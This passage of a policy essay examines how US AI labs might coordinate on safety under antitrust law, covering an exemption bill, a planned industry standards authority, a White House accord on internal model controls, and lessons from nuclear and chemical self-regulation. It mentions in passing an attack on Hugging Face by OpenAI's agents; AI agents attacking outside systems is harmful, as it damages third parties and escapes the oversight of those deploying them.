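A lab that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a covered risk, with no more than an insubstantial part of its action serving any other purpose. This could be hard for Lab A to prove, because it wants two months to investigate odd behaviour but also wants B to wait so that A doesn't lose customers. A court would have to decide whether A wanted B to wait to protect its market share or only to make the safety work affordable.

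The bill's list of conduct that stays illegal, such as price-fixing and dividing up markets, formally limits only the part about sharing information. For joint delays, the main protection is the test of purpose. The public would also find it hard to notice abuse, because the Justice Department would have to keep the notices secret. A customer might wait months for a product without learning that two companies had agreed to delay it. An earlier version, which Representative Bob Latta drafted as an amendment in June and the House Rules Committee (2026) published, also covered disruptions of infrastructure that threatened "national economic security". The July bill omits those words, which companies could have interpreted very broadly.

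The Attorney General could still ask a court to forbid a joint delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the labs had acted in good faith. Those risks include dangerous AI development by China, so an administration that opposed slowing down could argue that a joint delay by American labs was dangerous because it helped Chinese ones. President Trump, who has called fears about AI "a hoax", might well support that argument.

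The model for this bill is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014, government agencies announced that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyberattacks. Companies wanted more certainty, and Congress provided it 20 months later. A statute also protects companies from private lawsuits, which agency guidance can't do. But according to Roll Call, political objections have helped delay a long-term renewal of the 2015 law. A lab might therefore hesitate to build a permanent arrangement on a similar exemption.

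The bill's best chance of becoming law soon is as part of the annual defence bill. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Ashley Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, and in September a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the Banks–Schiff bill was part of it. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, but its announcement did not mention the exemption. Until Congress passes one, the labs remain under ordinary antitrust law.

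### A standards body of the labs' own

In July, Hassabis proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves. Brokers fund FINRA, and it can fine them or bar them from the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises it.

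Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reports that Hassabis's rivals Altman and Musk praised his proposal, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent". But the lab leaders had not all wanted the same kind of body. Amodei preferred a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from the first day. Altman wanted an American-led international forum resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's body would have begun with voluntary reviews under federal oversight, and passing them might later have become a condition for selling a model. He expected industry to provide most of the funding because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of compute.

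The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing such a body before Amodei's September essay. They wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not get enough support inside the Trump administration. By late September they were planning to go ahead without the government and hoped to start by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They do not appear to have launched the body yet.

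According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority, whose name is tentative, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had considered several well-known people to run it. They had not said what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

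Even without penalties, the Authority could solve some of the problems labs face in checking one another. If Anthropic and OpenAI had to report incidents in the same way, a rival could compare their reports. If all three labs agreed on which auditors were competent and independent, none could easily dismiss another's auditor as biased, although the labs would still be choosing their own auditors as a group.

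Government oversight matters for two reasons. First, FINRA's penalties work because the law stops brokers who leave it from trading, whereas a lab that left the Authority could go on selling its models. Second, courts have sometimes exempted rules from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them. The three labs would have no such supervisor to cite if they agreed to keep an untested model off the market or to boycott a company that refused the test. Without one, the Authority faces less legal risk when it publishes standards than when it enforces them.

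### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, has more members than the planned Authority but asks less of them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the people who signed for the companies: Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

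1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it is aligned, during training as well as after release. They should also keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

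These layers resemble a bank's risk management, and they could do some good at a company that lacked them. But the accord lets each company decide what counts as a dangerous capability and how much its auditor may see. A lab could have all four layers, learn from its auditor that a model was dangerous, and release it anyway without violating the accord.

The accord creates no legal duties. It says future laws might make sense, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu writes that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled, saying the companies were "accepting responsibility". A company that ignores the accord risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure, though his displeasure may matter a lot to a company that sells to the government.

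The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The president's approval probably makes a federal lawsuit over these meetings unlikely while he is in office. His approval doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so lawyers will still have to watch what the companies discuss.

### Nuclear plants and chemical companies

Two American industries created their own safety programmes after disasters. The nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The chemical industry adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield noted that researchers generally think INPO has worked better.

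INPO sends inspectors to each plant about every two years and gives it a score. It doesn't publish the scores, but the heads of the companies learn one another's, and the industry's insurer takes them into account. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees argues that the companies cooperated because a second serious accident anywhere could have ended nuclear power in the United States. The government also backed INPO. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then criticised the plant's owner so severely that it helped to force out the company's leaders.

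American plants had far fewer emergency shutdowns in the 1990s than in the early 1980s. INPO can't take all the credit, because the Commission tightened its own rules over the same period.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested Responsible Care more directly in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government to compare each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Member companies polluted more than comparable outsiders. They also improved no faster than outsiders after the programme began, and seem to have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can join for the reputation and then do little. The study can't show what members would have done without the programme, but a large benefit should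 have been visible.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned AI Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | INPO's visiting inspectors | Mostly the companies themselves | Certified outside auditors |
| What happens to a bad member | A poor score that peers and the insurer see | Very little | Undecided |
| Government role | A regulator that can close plants | General pollution laws | None planned |
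| Competition between members | Weak | Strong | Very strong |

AI labs share a fate somewhat as nuclear companies do, since the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents strengthened calls for rules for all of them. However, most American electricity companies had regional monopolies when they created INPO, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to run a reactor safely. OpenAI might lose customers by teaching Anthropic how to make its AI safer. The penalties, which are still undecided, are especially important because a careless AI lab has more to gain than a careless power company did.

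### Whether this is a cartel

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Gomez agrees AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect. Meta's Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the proposed standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Hadas Gold, 2026). Nvidia's Huang called the warnings about AI wiping out humanity irresponsible and unscientific, which is not quite the same as opposing the body.

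All three have commercial reasons for their views, though the objection could still be correct. Cohere and Meta compete with the three labs, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips if everyone slowed down.

The simplest version concerns cost. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and engineers that a complicated test would require, whereas a start-up would have to hire them. If passing cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earned $20 billion and 20% of one that earned $100 million. A threshold can mostly solve this problem by exempting small companies with ordinary models. Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all say they want to cover only the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe.

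A threshold doesn't help a developer that wants to release a frontier model openly. Suppose the Authority required every lab to monitor how people use its model and to be able to withdraw it. OpenAI could comply because its models run on computers it controls or can cut off. A company that lets anyone download its model can do neither, and users can cheaply undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The requirement would be a sensible precaution, but it would also eliminate the open models that compete with the three labs on price, and nobody could tell from the rule itself which of these effects its drafters wanted.

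The labs' best reply is that they know the most about testing frontier models, and that waiting for a neutral body could take years. This justifies asking them to help write the tests, but not giving them control over who passes. Open-model developers could have seats on the Authority, and a company that failed could appeal to someone who didn't work for a competitor. Federal oversight, which the labs originally wanted, would also have helped. For now, an excluded company's main protection is the antitrust law that also makes it hard for labs to pause together. That is a good reason to keep any exemption narrow, and in particular to keep boycotts illegal.

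### The labs outside the group

Any agreement among American labs has to take account of those that haven't joined. xAI signed the White House accord but is not one of the three companies planning the Authority, and no Chinese lab belongs to either. Meserole told Congress that foreign models used to be 12 to 18 months behind American ones, but that distillation had helped narrow the gap to 4 to 6 months. According to Just Security, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between closed and open models had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026.

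Restricting access to a model to prevent copying works only if every lab with an equally capable model does the same. If three American labs have such models, two of them might allow only trusted partners to use theirs for the first three months, to stop Chinese labs from copying them. But if the third puts its model on general sale immediately, Chinese labs can copy that one, and the other two will have lost three months of sales without preventing the copying. An agreement among all three would solve this problem, but it would restrict output, so it could be illegal *per se*. This is probably the best argument for the Banks–Schiff bill, which would let American labs protect their lead by taking precautions together.

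It also complicates the common objection that a slowdown in America would let China win the race. Suppose Chinese labs owe half their speed to copying. If American labs withheld their newest models, Chinese labs would need 12 months instead of 6 to close a six-month gap. That would give American labs some extra time, but Chinese labs would keep improving.

Lifland thinks this is nowhere near enough. The AI Futures Project estimates that requiring American labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones, as Amodei has proposed, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. That would be useful, but far short of the many years that Lifland thinks the safety work needs. The delay is also already comparable to the whole American lead on Meserole's figures, so American labs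 can coordinate on how to use their lead but can't gain those years by coordinating only with each other.

He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government was determined to race anyway, he would have American labs resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei thinks that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

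An agreement between American labs may be most of what is needed if Amodei is right about how long the safety work will take, but it is only a beginning if Lifland is right. Neither can be confident, because nobody has made a superintelligent AI safe before, and the people making the estimates already disagree about how dangerous it would be.

Domestic coordination could still help with an international deal. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American promise to slow down if American labs couldn't agree among themselves, and the methods for checking Anthropic and OpenAI might later be useful for checking DeepSeek. In September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, so there is some interest in going beyond domestic coordination. A treaty that Congress wrote into law would also remove most of the antitrust problem, since,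 as Felstead explains, a lab that stops to comply with a statute isn't conspiring with anyone.
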